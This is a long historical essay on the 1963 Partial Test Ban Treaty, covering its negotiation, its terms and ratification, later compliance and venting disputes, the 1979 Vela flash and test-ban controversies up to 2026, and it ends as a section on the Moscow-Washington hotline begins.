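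American, British and Soviet diplomats met in New York in January 1963 but did not reach agreement. The Western side wanted to know what an inspection would involve before it settled on a number of inspections. Goodby hoped that if inspectors had enough freedom at each site, Congress might accept five visits a year, but he doubted the Senate would ever accept three. The Soviet diplomats would discuss procedure only after the West had accepted their number. Kennedy had authorised his representative, William Foster, to settle for five, so at their closest the two sides were only two inspections apart. Burr and Montford think other disputes would have prevented a treaty anyway.

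### What a quota could catch

Suppose that 100 seismic events a year remain unidentified, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that a visit to the site of a secret test always exposes it. If one of the 100 events is a secret test, 20 inspections have a 20 per cent chance of finding it and three inspections have a 3 per cent chance.

Inspectors are more likely to catch a country that tests repeatedly. With five secret tests among the 100 events, the first inspection misses all of them with probability 95/100, the second with 94/99 and the third with 93/98. The product is 0.856, so three inspections have about a 14 per cent chance of catching at least one test.

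| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, for example by using intelligence about digging or by starting with tremors in places that rarely have earthquakes. If they could narrow the list to 20 events that included the one secret test, three visits would have a 15 per cent chance of including it. But a visit to the right site might fail to find the evidence, and a well-muffled test might never appear on the list.

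Dean also thought a quota of three inspections would be less useful than it looked. The Americans would never want to use their last one, because that would leave none for the rest of the year. If they used one early, they would argue about whether they could spare another.

The calculation does not show how much risk of exposure is enough to deter a government. Khrushchev had argued in 1959 that even a few visits would have a "sobering effect". McNamara was willing to accept some risk of cheating because he thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want to stop testing even if they could be sure that the Soviet Union had stopped, so a larger quota would have done little to persuade them.

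### Why Khrushchev feared inspectors

In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer. He said that the Western scientists who wanted inspections were helping their governments to bring spies into the Soviet Union. He had reason to worry about spies, because a few months earlier Soviet counter-intelligence had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had given the Americans and British valuable information about Soviet strategic forces.

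He also worried about what an honest inspector might see. Inspectors, he wrote in his memoirs, "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Soviet missile force was smaller, and keeping its location secret helped to protect it because an attacker would have to find the missiles to destroy them.

Kennedy offered to accept reasonable precautions against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. But he would not limit inspections to earthquake zones, because an unexplained tremor anywhere else would be especially suspicious. He acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive military installation, but thought the two governments could reach an arrangement. The inspections most useful to the United States were therefore among those the Soviet Union had most reason to fear.

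A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors, because explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water could be detected from outside the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had suggested an atmospheric ban in 1959, more than two years before Kennedy and Macmillan's proposal. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties at the new eighteen-nation disarmament conference in Geneva, one comprehensive and the other limited to those three environments. Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, had drafted most of the limited treaty.

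The Soviet government rejected both. It objected that a limited ban would let the United States keep improving its weapons underground. This was true, and McNamara had told Kennedy about a month earlier that under a limited treaty the United States would also not have to worry about Soviet cheating underground.

### From private letters to the Moscow talks

On 15 April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan sent Khrushchev a joint letter, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). They noted that the gap between the sides had narrowed to three inspections versus seven, and offered to send senior representatives to Moscow. Macmillan had pressed for a test ban more steadily than Kennedy. Goodby called Macmillan the "unsung hero" of the treaty, and used to give his own ideas to the British embassy so that they would reach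 Kennedy through Macmillan.

Khrushchev agreed to receive the envoys, and Kennedy announced the talks in a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He called for efforts to reduce Cold War tensions and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The writer Norman Cousins, who had met Khrushchev secretly several times, influenced the text. According to the Office of the Historian, Khrushchev later told the American envoy that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Goodby thought that, after the confusion over Dean, Kennedy's public pledge reassured Khrushchev that he was dealing with someone who could speak for the American government.

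On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev accused the West of using inspection as a cover for spying and proposed a ban in the three environments. He also called for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He had rejected a limited ban until that spring. The CIA attributed the change to several motives, including the spread of nuclear weapons, the quarrel with China and a wish to cut defence spending. In a conversation in Moscow two weeks later, Khrushchev talked at length about spending less on missiles and investing in fertiliser, which offers some support for the last motive.

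Kennedy sent W. Averell Harriman, who had been ambassador to Moscow during the Second World War, and Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham, his minister for science. Both envoys were to try for a comprehensive treaty first. Hailsham's instructions were to accept any limited ban the Americans and Soviets agreed on, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department of State*.

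That attempt lasted only part of one afternoon. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened the meeting of 15 July by withdrawing even the offer of two or three inspections. He would still allow automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", but no inspectors. When Harriman assured him that the United States had no intention of spying, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, and Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

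At the same meeting, Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, airfields, ports and main roads to guard against surprise attack, in return for similar access in the West. Harriman asked whether the offer included missile bases, which it did not. Khrushchev could evidently accept foreign inspectors in some places, which suggests that his objection to inspection depended on what they might find.

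The two sides exchanged drafts of a limited treaty. The Soviet draft named France as a party, but Harriman and Hailsham said they could not negotiate for an absent government. Khrushchev agreed to remove the reference, while reserving his position if France stayed out. The non-aggression pact was harder to settle because NATO governments did not recognise East Germany. The Western envoys insisted on consulting their allies, and the final communiqué left the matter for later discussion. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

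### China and the limits of cooperation

Harriman had also come to ask about China, which was preparing its first nuclear test. In January he had suggested to Kennedy that cooperation with Moscow might "compel China to stop nuclear development", according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy and his advisers also considered military action. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting on the test ban on 21 June 1963. The entry mentions an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear sites, which the State Department's published version omits.

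Kennedy instructed Harriman to explore whether the Soviet Union might join in action against the Chinese programme. When Harriman raised the subject on 15 July, Khrushchev told him to go to Peking, if he could get a visa. Khrushchev said that exploding a bomb was much easier than building an arsenal, and later argued that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons. The record shows American hints and a Soviet refusal to discuss them, but no agreed plan or formal proposal to attack.

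Khrushchev seemed interested in isolating China politically. On 18 July Harriman suggested, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*, that Khrushchev wanted as many states as possible to sign, so that China would be alone in rejecting a ban popular in the developing world. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had told him that pressure from "all 130 countries", especially in Africa, would be extremely great. Harriman called his theory too nebulous to affect his tactics, but it fits the timing, because Chinese and Soviet communist leaders were holding bitter talks in Moscow during the same weeks. In September a State Department intelligence report, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963), concluded that the Soviet leadership clearly opposed a Chinese bomb.

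Harriman told Khrushchev that no country could acquire a nuclear capability without atmospheric tests, which the treaty would ban. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted this, since a new nuclear power could test underground at greater expense, but they thought a limited ban was worth trying.

### What the treaty says

The preamble states the aim of ending all nuclear tests "for all time" and commits the original parties to further negotiations. The binding obligations follow in five short articles, which *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (Bechhoefer, 1973) prints in full.

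Article I bans any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water at any place under a party's jurisdiction or control. It also bans explosions in any other environment, which in practice means underground, if they cause radioactive debris to be present outside that state's territorial limits. Without this rule, a government could have buried a bomb under a few feet of loose soil and called the test underground. Radioactive gas or particles may vent into the air as long as they stay within the country's borders, which gives a large country more latitude than a small one. The text sets no minimum amount of debris.

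The article covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests because the Soviet negotiators rejected an American proposal to exempt peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals. Without those words, a government could have described a weapon test as an engineering project. A second paragraph forbids parties to cause, encourage or take part in an explosion that would break these rules. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate that this would bar the United States from giving weapon designs or materials to a state that was testing, or planned to test, in the three environments.

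Article II lets any party propose an amendment, and one third of the parties can require a conference to consider it. An amendment needs approval from a majority of all parties, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so each of those three has a veto.

**Article III** opens the treaty to every state and brings it into force once the three original parties have ratified it. **Article IV** gives it unlimited duration and contains the withdrawal clause. **Article V** makes the English and Russian texts equally authentic. No article provides for inspection, an international monitoring body or a procedure for settling disputes, so each government has to monitor the others with national technical means.

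The withdrawal clause caused the most difficulty in the Moscow talks. The Joint Chiefs had asked for one, and the White House needed it to win Senate support. American officials were thinking particularly of China, whose tests might make the United States want to resume its own. The August 1962 draft contained a withdrawal procedure that included a conference of the signatories and could have taken 120 days. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that no clause was necessary because any sovereign state could leave a treaty. Bechhoefer finds no support for that view in international law. Omitting the clause would also have bound the United States more tightly in practice, since Washington would probably have felt obliged to justify a withdrawal, while Moscow could simply have announced one.

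Harriman told Gromyko that there could be no treaty without a withdrawal clause. He proposed allowing withdrawal in response to nuclear explosions, but Gromyko would not accept that wording, possibly because it referred too plainly to China. The final text instead allows a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" jeopardise its supreme interests, and requires three months' notice. Each party judges for itself whether this condition has been met, and some American critics complained that this reduced the obligation almost to nothing.

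### Ratification in the United States

The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs would probably have defeated it. In April the Chiefs had insisted that the United States needed tests in every environment to stay ahead. On 12 August they endorsed the treaty, partly because they expected it to widen the split between Moscow and Peking. They still worried that "euphoria" would weaken Western vigilance, and thought that the Soviet Union was ahead in testing very large weapons.

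The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the treaty on condition of four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-supported weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric testing, and better means of monitoring other countries. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser who had gone to Moscow with Harriman, later said that the Chiefs had charged a "high price". Keeping ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready for atmospheric tests cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993. The safeguards made ratification possible, but they also committed the government to underground testing, which a comprehensive ban would have to stop.

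Edward Teller opposed the limited treaty as firmly as he had opposed a comprehensive one. He told senators that the United States needed atmospheric tests to develop a missile defence, and that the Soviet Union had gained an advantage from its tests in 1961 and 1962. McNamara replied that the main uncertainties were about the radars and interceptor missiles, and that underground tests could improve the warheads. The administration could not prove that the tests it would give up were unimportant, but Teller was asking the Senate to reject the treaty for a defence whose usefulness was in doubt.

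Other critics, including Eisenhower, feared that a ban on "any other nuclear explosion" might prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war. The State Department's Legal Adviser said it would not, because the treaty concerned testing in peacetime. Admiral Arleigh Burke thought the wording left the Soviet Union free to test in its internal waters. Bechhoefer considers this far-fetched, since the treaty bans every underwater nuclear explosion and mentions territorial waters and the high seas only as examples.

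Kennedy courted Republican senators, and public opinion favoured the treaty. The Senate approved it on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 votes more than the required two-thirds majority. It came into force on 10 October.

### The French and Chinese refusals

President Charles de Gaulle wanted a French nuclear force that did not depend on the United States. Kennedy wrote to him offering to explore alternatives that might make French tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water unnecessary, strongly hinting that the United States would share weapon technology. De Gaulle answered that accepting help with conditions on the use of French weapons would be incompatible with France's sovereignty. He also objected that the treaty left the American and Soviet arsenals intact.

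The Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud. It argued that the three powers could continue to test underground, build weapons and threaten others with them, while countries without nuclear weapons gave up the easiest way to develop their own. It called instead for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. The criticism of unequal terms had some merit, but China also had a more immediate reason to refuse, because it was preparing an atmospheric test, which it carried out on 16 October 1964.

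## How far the Partial Test Ban Treaty was observed

The parties to the PTBT observed its central ban much better than its rule on radioactive debris. No party has openly tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water since the treaty came into force in October 1963, although one of them may have done so secretly in 1979. But underground tests in the United States and the Soviet Union sent radioactive material across their borders, which Article I also forbids. The two governments kept most of their complaints about this private until the 1980s.

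### Watching for explosions

The treaty left each government to monitor the others with its own instruments. In the United States, the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) did this with a worldwide network that used all four methods the Geneva experts had listed in 1958. Of these, collecting debris gives the best proof that an explosion was nuclear. To watch for explosions in space, where there is no air to carry a pressure wave, the United States relied on the Vela satellites, which detected X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. It launched the first two within days of the treaty taking effect. Later ones also carried light sensors to detect explosions in the atmosphere.

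Britain helped to extend the network. According to the National Security Archive (2013), which worked from heavily censored files, the United States offered equipment for British stations at home and in South Africa, Mauritius, Pakistan, Fiji and Australia, under the code name Clear Sky. The two governments were willing to admit that the stations monitored nuclear activity, but kept AFTAC's part secret. In a separate note, they promised to consult immediately if they suspected a breach of the treaty.

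### The flash of September 1979

A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice. The fireball shines first, then the shock wave heats the surrounding air until it is opaque and hides the fireball. As the shock wave cools, the fireball's light comes through again and lasts longer. On 22 September 1979 a ten-year-old Vela satellite recorded a double flash somewhere in a vast area of the South Atlantic and Indian oceans. The shape of the signal suggested an explosion of two or three kilotons. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and other evidence had confirmed all of them as nuclear tests.

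This time the signal was not confirmed. American aircraft searched for debris and found none. The satellite's two light sensors also disagreed about the brightness of the second flash, which they had not done in known tests. A White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

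Other evidence pointed to a bomb. The US Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sound signals to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico picked up a ripple in the upper atmosphere at about the right time. Sheep slaughtered in south-eastern Australia in the following weeks had traces of iodine-131, a short-lived product of nuclear fission, in their thyroid glands. In February 1980, President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright re-examined the sound and iodine data in 2018 and argued that they fitted a nuclear test near the islands.

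The evidence probably favours a nuclear test, though each piece of it may have an innocent explanation and the American government has not released the whole record. The Ruina panel's members were serious scientists, but they worked for an administration that would have faced a very awkward decision about Israel if they had concluded that there had been a test.

Israel is the leading suspect, either alone or with South African help. South African officials later maintained that their own country had not completed a usable device by that date. Both countries were parties to the PTBT, so a test by either would clearly have violated its central ban. (France, which some analysts also considered, was not a party.) Israel would have had a motive to test. In April 1964 an American intelligence committee judged that a new nuclear power would need to carry out at least one test, and that neither cost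 nor geology would prevent it from testing underground, which the treaty allowed. But an underground test would have been difficult to conceal in a country as small as Israel, so an Israeli government that wanted to keep its arsenal unacknowledged had good reason to test far from home.

### What counted as debris

The rule on underground tests was harder to keep, and the parties never agreed on what "radioactive debris" meant. Goodby and his fellow drafters knew that some venting was likely, but negotiators did not seriously discuss the wording at Geneva or in Moscow.

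The United States took "debris" to mean both radioactive particles and radioactive gases, while the Soviet Union counted only particles. Gases such as xenon and krypton seep through cracks that trap most particles, so a test could comply with the Soviet reading and violate the American one. The Soviet reading had some support in the treaty's Russian text, which is as authentic as the English. It speaks of radioactive *osadki*, meaning fallout or precipitation, which describes particles better than gases, since hardly any of the gas settles on the ground.

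Neither reading does much to excuse accidents or small amounts of debris. The article covers what an explosion causes, whatever the engineers intended. It also sets no minimum, so a strict reader would find a violation if even a few harmless particles, detectable only with a very sensitive instrument, crossed a border.

### The venting record

The first dispute followed a Soviet test on 15 January 1965, whose debris AFTAC collected in the Far East. Four days later Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and acknowledged that the testers might have misjudged the yield or the depth. The test, now known as Chagan, was in fact an excavation experiment of about 140 kilotons, meant to blast out a crater for a reservoir. Dobrynin essentially denied that any debris could have crossed the border. The United States replied in writing that its scientific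 findings showed otherwise.

American officials disagreed about whether Chagan violated the treaty. CIA and State Department officials thought it did, but Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, did not. The AEC was planning its own nuclear excavations, which a strict reading of the treaty would have made difficult.

In April 1966 an American weapon test called Pin Stripe opened a crack in the Nevada desert and released a cloud of radioactive gas, which drifted towards the Midwest. Officials switched a herd of dairy cows from grazing to stored feed, because cows that eat contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine into their milk. After measuring people's thyroid glands, the AEC concluded that there was no health risk. *Red Star*, the Soviet military newspaper, called the incident tragic. But the record does not show that the cloud left the United States, so Pin Stripe may have been legal under either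 reading of the treaty.

A much larger Soviet test, of about 1.2 megatons, vented on 27 October 1966, and another vented on 18 December. Dobrynin again denied that there was a problem. Foy Kohler, an assistant secretary of state, suggested talks to reconcile the two readings of the treaty. In February 1967 Dobrynin said that Moscow would consider the idea, but asked Washington to stop raising the incidents because others could exploit them to undermine the treaty. It is unclear whether the talks took place.

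The worst American release came on 18 December 1970 from a test called Baneberry. The ground fractured, and a cloud of gas and particles rose to 8,000 feet. A mistake by the test controller delayed the warning, so radiation reached a camp where hundreds of people worked. The AEC stopped underground testing for six months while it improved containment. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that Baneberry had released 6.7 million curies of radioactivity, compared with about 54,000 from all American tests since then.

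Canadian instruments detected particles from the Baneberry test. The test is therefore hard to defend under either reading of the treaty, since even on Moscow's narrow reading the treaty forbade letting particles cross a border. Canada raised the matter but made no formal protest. When Dobrynin brought it up on 6 January 1971, an American official handed him a note about venting from Soviet tests the previous month. Three weeks later Dobrynin returned with evidence that Baneberry's debris had crossed the border, and denied that the Soviet tests had released any debris.

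### The gentlemen's agreement

By then the two governments routinely kept such exchanges quiet. In December 1971 Holsey Handyside, a State Department official, told a British diplomat that the United States wanted to remind the Soviets of "the existing gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". He may not have meant a formal understanding. The practice seems to have developed from the mid-1960s because it suited both sides.

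Handyside was about to protest against a Soviet test of 27 September 1971, which he called the worst since October 1966. He said that Soviet tests had vented six times in the past year and that Washington did not raise every case. Washington protested partly to have a record to show Congress and to answer any Soviet propaganda about American tests. It also hoped that better containment would reduce public opposition to "all nuclear testing". By not raising every case, Washington therefore protected the testing programmes as well as the treaty.

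The Soviet government replied in January 1972 with its usual denial and asked about an American test. Viktor Isakov, a Soviet diplomat, said he had thought there was an understanding not to keep mentioning small events, but Jack Matlock, who ran the State Department's Soviet desk, said this one had not been small.

Private protests did little to improve Soviet containment. Several large Soviet tests vented radioactive gas in the autumn of 1973, and one produced the highest level the United States had detected from a Soviet test since October 1966. State Department analysts thought the Soviet engineers had tried to reduce the leak but must have known that some gas would escape the country. They recommended a strong message, but Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Rush approved only a routine protest.

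After more megaton-size Soviet tests vented in the autumn of 1975, officials proposed sending a complaint in Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's name, but he refused. The note that went to Dobrynin that December nevertheless opened with the Secretary of State's compliments, so his staff may have gone around him. The most powerful test ban officials in Washington evidently did not think venting was worth a serious quarrel with Moscow. American engineers had a stronger reason to fix the problem, because a radioactive cloud over Nevada made the front pages, while Soviet officials faced little public pressure.

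The Reagan administration made the dispute public by accusing the Soviet Union of violating the rule on debris. In May 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor accident, it also acknowledged the long series of secret protests. The dispute resumed in March 1987, shortly after the Soviet Union ended a 19-month pause in testing that the United States had refused to join. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Violates A-Test Pacts, Soviets Claim*, President Ronald Reagan told Congress that Soviet tests regularly released nuclear debris, and the State Department complained that fallout from a test on 26 February had left Soviet territory. Soviet diplomats in Washington refused to accept the protest. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, answered that American tests had sent radioactive material abroad in "flagrant violation" of the 1963 treaty. Both accusations had some basis, although the declassified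 record contains many more Soviet releases than American ones.

### NICE DOG

Another American activity, a programme called NICE DOG, raised doubts about compliance with the second paragraph of Article I, which forbids a party to take part in someone else's prohibited test. The programme was meant to measure the explosions from French tests, which were still taking place over the Pacific. The Pentagon wanted intelligence about French weapons, but it also wanted data on the effects of nuclear explosions in the air, which it could no longer get from tests of its own.

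In March 1972 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird argued that the United States would observe the French tests independently and so would comply with the treaty. State Department officials objected that such close monitoring was almost "participation". Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, overruled them. The next year the military proposed flying helicopters near the test site and sending radar signals through the mushroom cloud to gather data for American missile defence. The interagency committee that authorised intelligence operations approved the plan and told the Pentagon to inform the French about the helicopters to avoid collisions.

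Laird's defence is reasonable for the 1972 programme, since France would have tested anyway and watching a test does not normally count as taking part in it. The 1973 plan is harder to defend, because the United States was now coordinating with France, if only through safety messages, to obtain the sort of data it had lost access to under the treaty. It was also secretly assisting the French nuclear programme and had avoided criticising French tests since 1969. None of this proves a violation, because the treaty does not define participation and no other party appears to have challenged NICE DOG.

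### What happened to testing and fallout

The table below gives commonly used counts of nuclear tests, which vary by a test or two between sources. The first two columns include the few explosions in space and under water.

| Country | Tests above ground or under water, to August 1963 | The same, after August 1963 | Underground tests, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 0 | 815 |
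| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 496 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 160 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The five countries carried out 459 tests in the banned environments before the treaty and 69 afterwards, all by the two that had refused to sign it. (The National Security Archive gives higher figures for American and Soviet atmospheric tests before the treaty, 331 and 221, but these match the usual totals for tests in every environment.)

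The treaty moved the superpowers' testing underground but did not reduce it. The United States carried out 331 of its 1,030 tests before the treaty, an average of about 18 a year from 1945 to August 1963. It carried out the other 699 between the treaty and its last test in 1992, or about 24 a year. The Soviet Union tested underground only twice before the treaty and 494 times afterwards.

Fallout declined. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's annual dose from atmospheric tests peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources, and had dropped to about 0.005 millisieverts by 2000. The peak came after the last big tests because debris from a megaton explosion can stay in the stratosphere for a year or more before it falls. Carbon-14 in the northern hemisphere's air, which the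 tests had nearly doubled, also began to decline in the mid-1960s. The National Security Archive's *Current "Mini-Nukes" Debate Echoes Test Ban Failure 40 Years Ago* (2003) suggests that the treaty can count as a major public health success to the extent that it stopped the superpowers' atmospheric testing.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both finished their atmospheric test series by the end of 1962, so fallout would have declined for a while even without a treaty. But they had also stopped testing in 1958 and resumed within three years with the largest series ever, and the treaty kept the second pause from ending the same way.

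### France and China

France moved its nuclear testing to the Pacific in 1966 and tested there in the atmosphere for most of the next eight years. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which in June 1973 ordered it to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory. The French government denied that the court had jurisdiction and went on testing. Greenpeace and governments around the Pacific continued to press France to stop, and it held its last atmospheric tests in 1974.

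By then France could also test underground. In 1973 French officials had asked the United States for help with underground testing, and in June 1975 Kissinger recorded President Gerald Ford's approval of limited technical assistance to keep French tests below ground. Underground testing was expensive, though, and in 1973 the State Department estimated that it would cost France an additional $15–20 million.

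After its first test in 1964, China ignored American calls to sign the treaty. When fallout from a Chinese test reached the United States in 1976, a Chinese diplomat said that Washington had "no credentials" to raise the question, because it had done atmospheric testing itself. In October 1980 another Chinese official told the American embassy that China needed to test in the air until it could test underground, and that American help would let it do so sooner. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010) reports that Carter had secretly offered such help to the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, in January 1979, to the dismay of State Department officials who feared it would weaken support for a comprehensive ban. The Chinese test of 16 October 1980 was the last atmospheric test that any country has acknowledged.

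France stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere eleven years after the treaty was signed, and China stopped seventeen years after, though neither had joined it. Pressure from neighbours clearly mattered in the French case. But both countries could still test underground, and the evidence suggests that this mattered to both.

### The treaties of 1974 and 1996

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. That is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so weapon designers still had much freedom. A companion treaty in 1976 set the same limit for individual peaceful explosions. For groups of explosions with a combined yield above 150 kilotons, it allowed foreign observers on the site, which Khrushchev had refused in 1963.

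The United States did not ratify either treaty until 1990, which made compliance with the threshold harder to check. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* explains that the two governments were to exchange geological data and the results of calibration tests only when they exchanged ratifications. Without the data, analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic magnitude.

The old seismic problem could then make a legal test look illegal. Under the formula later developed for the main Soviet test site, an explosion of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.1. Under the Nevada formula, the same magnitude corresponds to about 470 kilotons. American analysts corrected for the difference between the sites but disagreed over how large the correction should be. The Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union appeared to be exceeding the limit, and *Pravda* made the same charge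 against the United States. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, which opened the way to ratification.

Carter's negotiators had come closer to a comprehensive ban between 1977 and 1980. By then the United States had dropped its demand for a quota of compulsory inspections, the issue on which the talks of the early 1960s had failed. American officials reasoned that no government would admit inspectors to the site of a real violation, even if the treaty required it, and that a refusal would itself be evidence. The Soviet Union agreed to host ten unmanned seismic stations. The talks slowed and then lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's election.

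The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 banned all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. It also created an international monitoring system, which the PTBT lacked. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that more than 90 per cent of the system's 337 planned facilities were complete, including all 32 in Russia (Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*).

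The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, because all 44 countries named in it must ratify it first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty has 179 parties but that nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The monitoring stations already operate, but inspectors cannot visit the site of a suspected test until the treaty comes into force.

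### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the "Department of War", his name for the Defense Department, to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia responded by threatening to resume testing. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests American warheads, and that it constantly tests them without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought Trump meant missile tests, and later statements by his vice-president and defence secretary did not settle the matter.

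In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) reported that he said officials had not discussed atmospheric tests, but that he did not rule out underground explosions. An underground American test would not violate the PTBT if the United States kept the debris inside its borders. Such a test would be hard to reconcile with the American signature on the CTBT, since signatories are supposed not to defeat a treaty's purpose while ratification is pending.

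DiNanno justified the idea by repeating American charges that Russia and China had secretly tested underground, which both deny. The most detailed charge concerns 22 June 2020, when a monitoring station in Kazakhstan recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 from Lop Nur, China's test site, about 450 miles away. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said in February 2026 that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but an explosion. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he said China had muffled the test by carrying it out in a large underground chamber.

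Independent experts were less certain. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring institute, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but that a natural event was still possible because the signal was weak and came from a single station. Floyd's organisation had recorded two tiny events twelve seconds apart but could not determine their cause. Its network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

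The formula for the main Soviet test site would put an unmuffled blast of magnitude 2.75 at only about five tonnes, though this is far outside the range of explosions the formula was meant for. A muffled blast could have been much larger. That possibility makes Yeaw's accusation difficult to refute, but it also means the seismic record alone cannot prove it. The physicists at Geneva in 1959 had the same argument about bombs many times this size.

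American scientists have since tried to improve the data. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency within the Department of Energy that maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to the allegations against China. A few days earlier, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) had cited a Wall Street Journal report that American officials were quietly talking with China about its growing arsenal, amid doubts about China's compliance with the test ban.

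Some American experts think that resuming explosive tests would help the United States less than its rivals. Those in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use them to catch up. The test totals support this view, at least for China, which has acknowledged 45 tests compared with 1,030 by the United States.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient", because the three countries had been discussing nuclear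 matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results.

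## The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline on 20 June 1963, ten days after Kennedy's speech at American University and less than a month before the Moscow talks on the test ban. The idea was older than the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the crisis gave both governments a reason to act on it.

### Messages in the Cuban missile crisis

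In mid-October 1962 an American U-2 photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. For the next six days the two leaders bargained mostly by letter.

According to a 1963 New York Times report quoted in Dead Presidents Daily (2007), messages went through the two embassies over ordinary commercial channels, and coding, transmitting, decoding, translating and delivering them often took hours. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled in his memoirs that a Western Union messenger came by bicycle to collect his coded telegrams.

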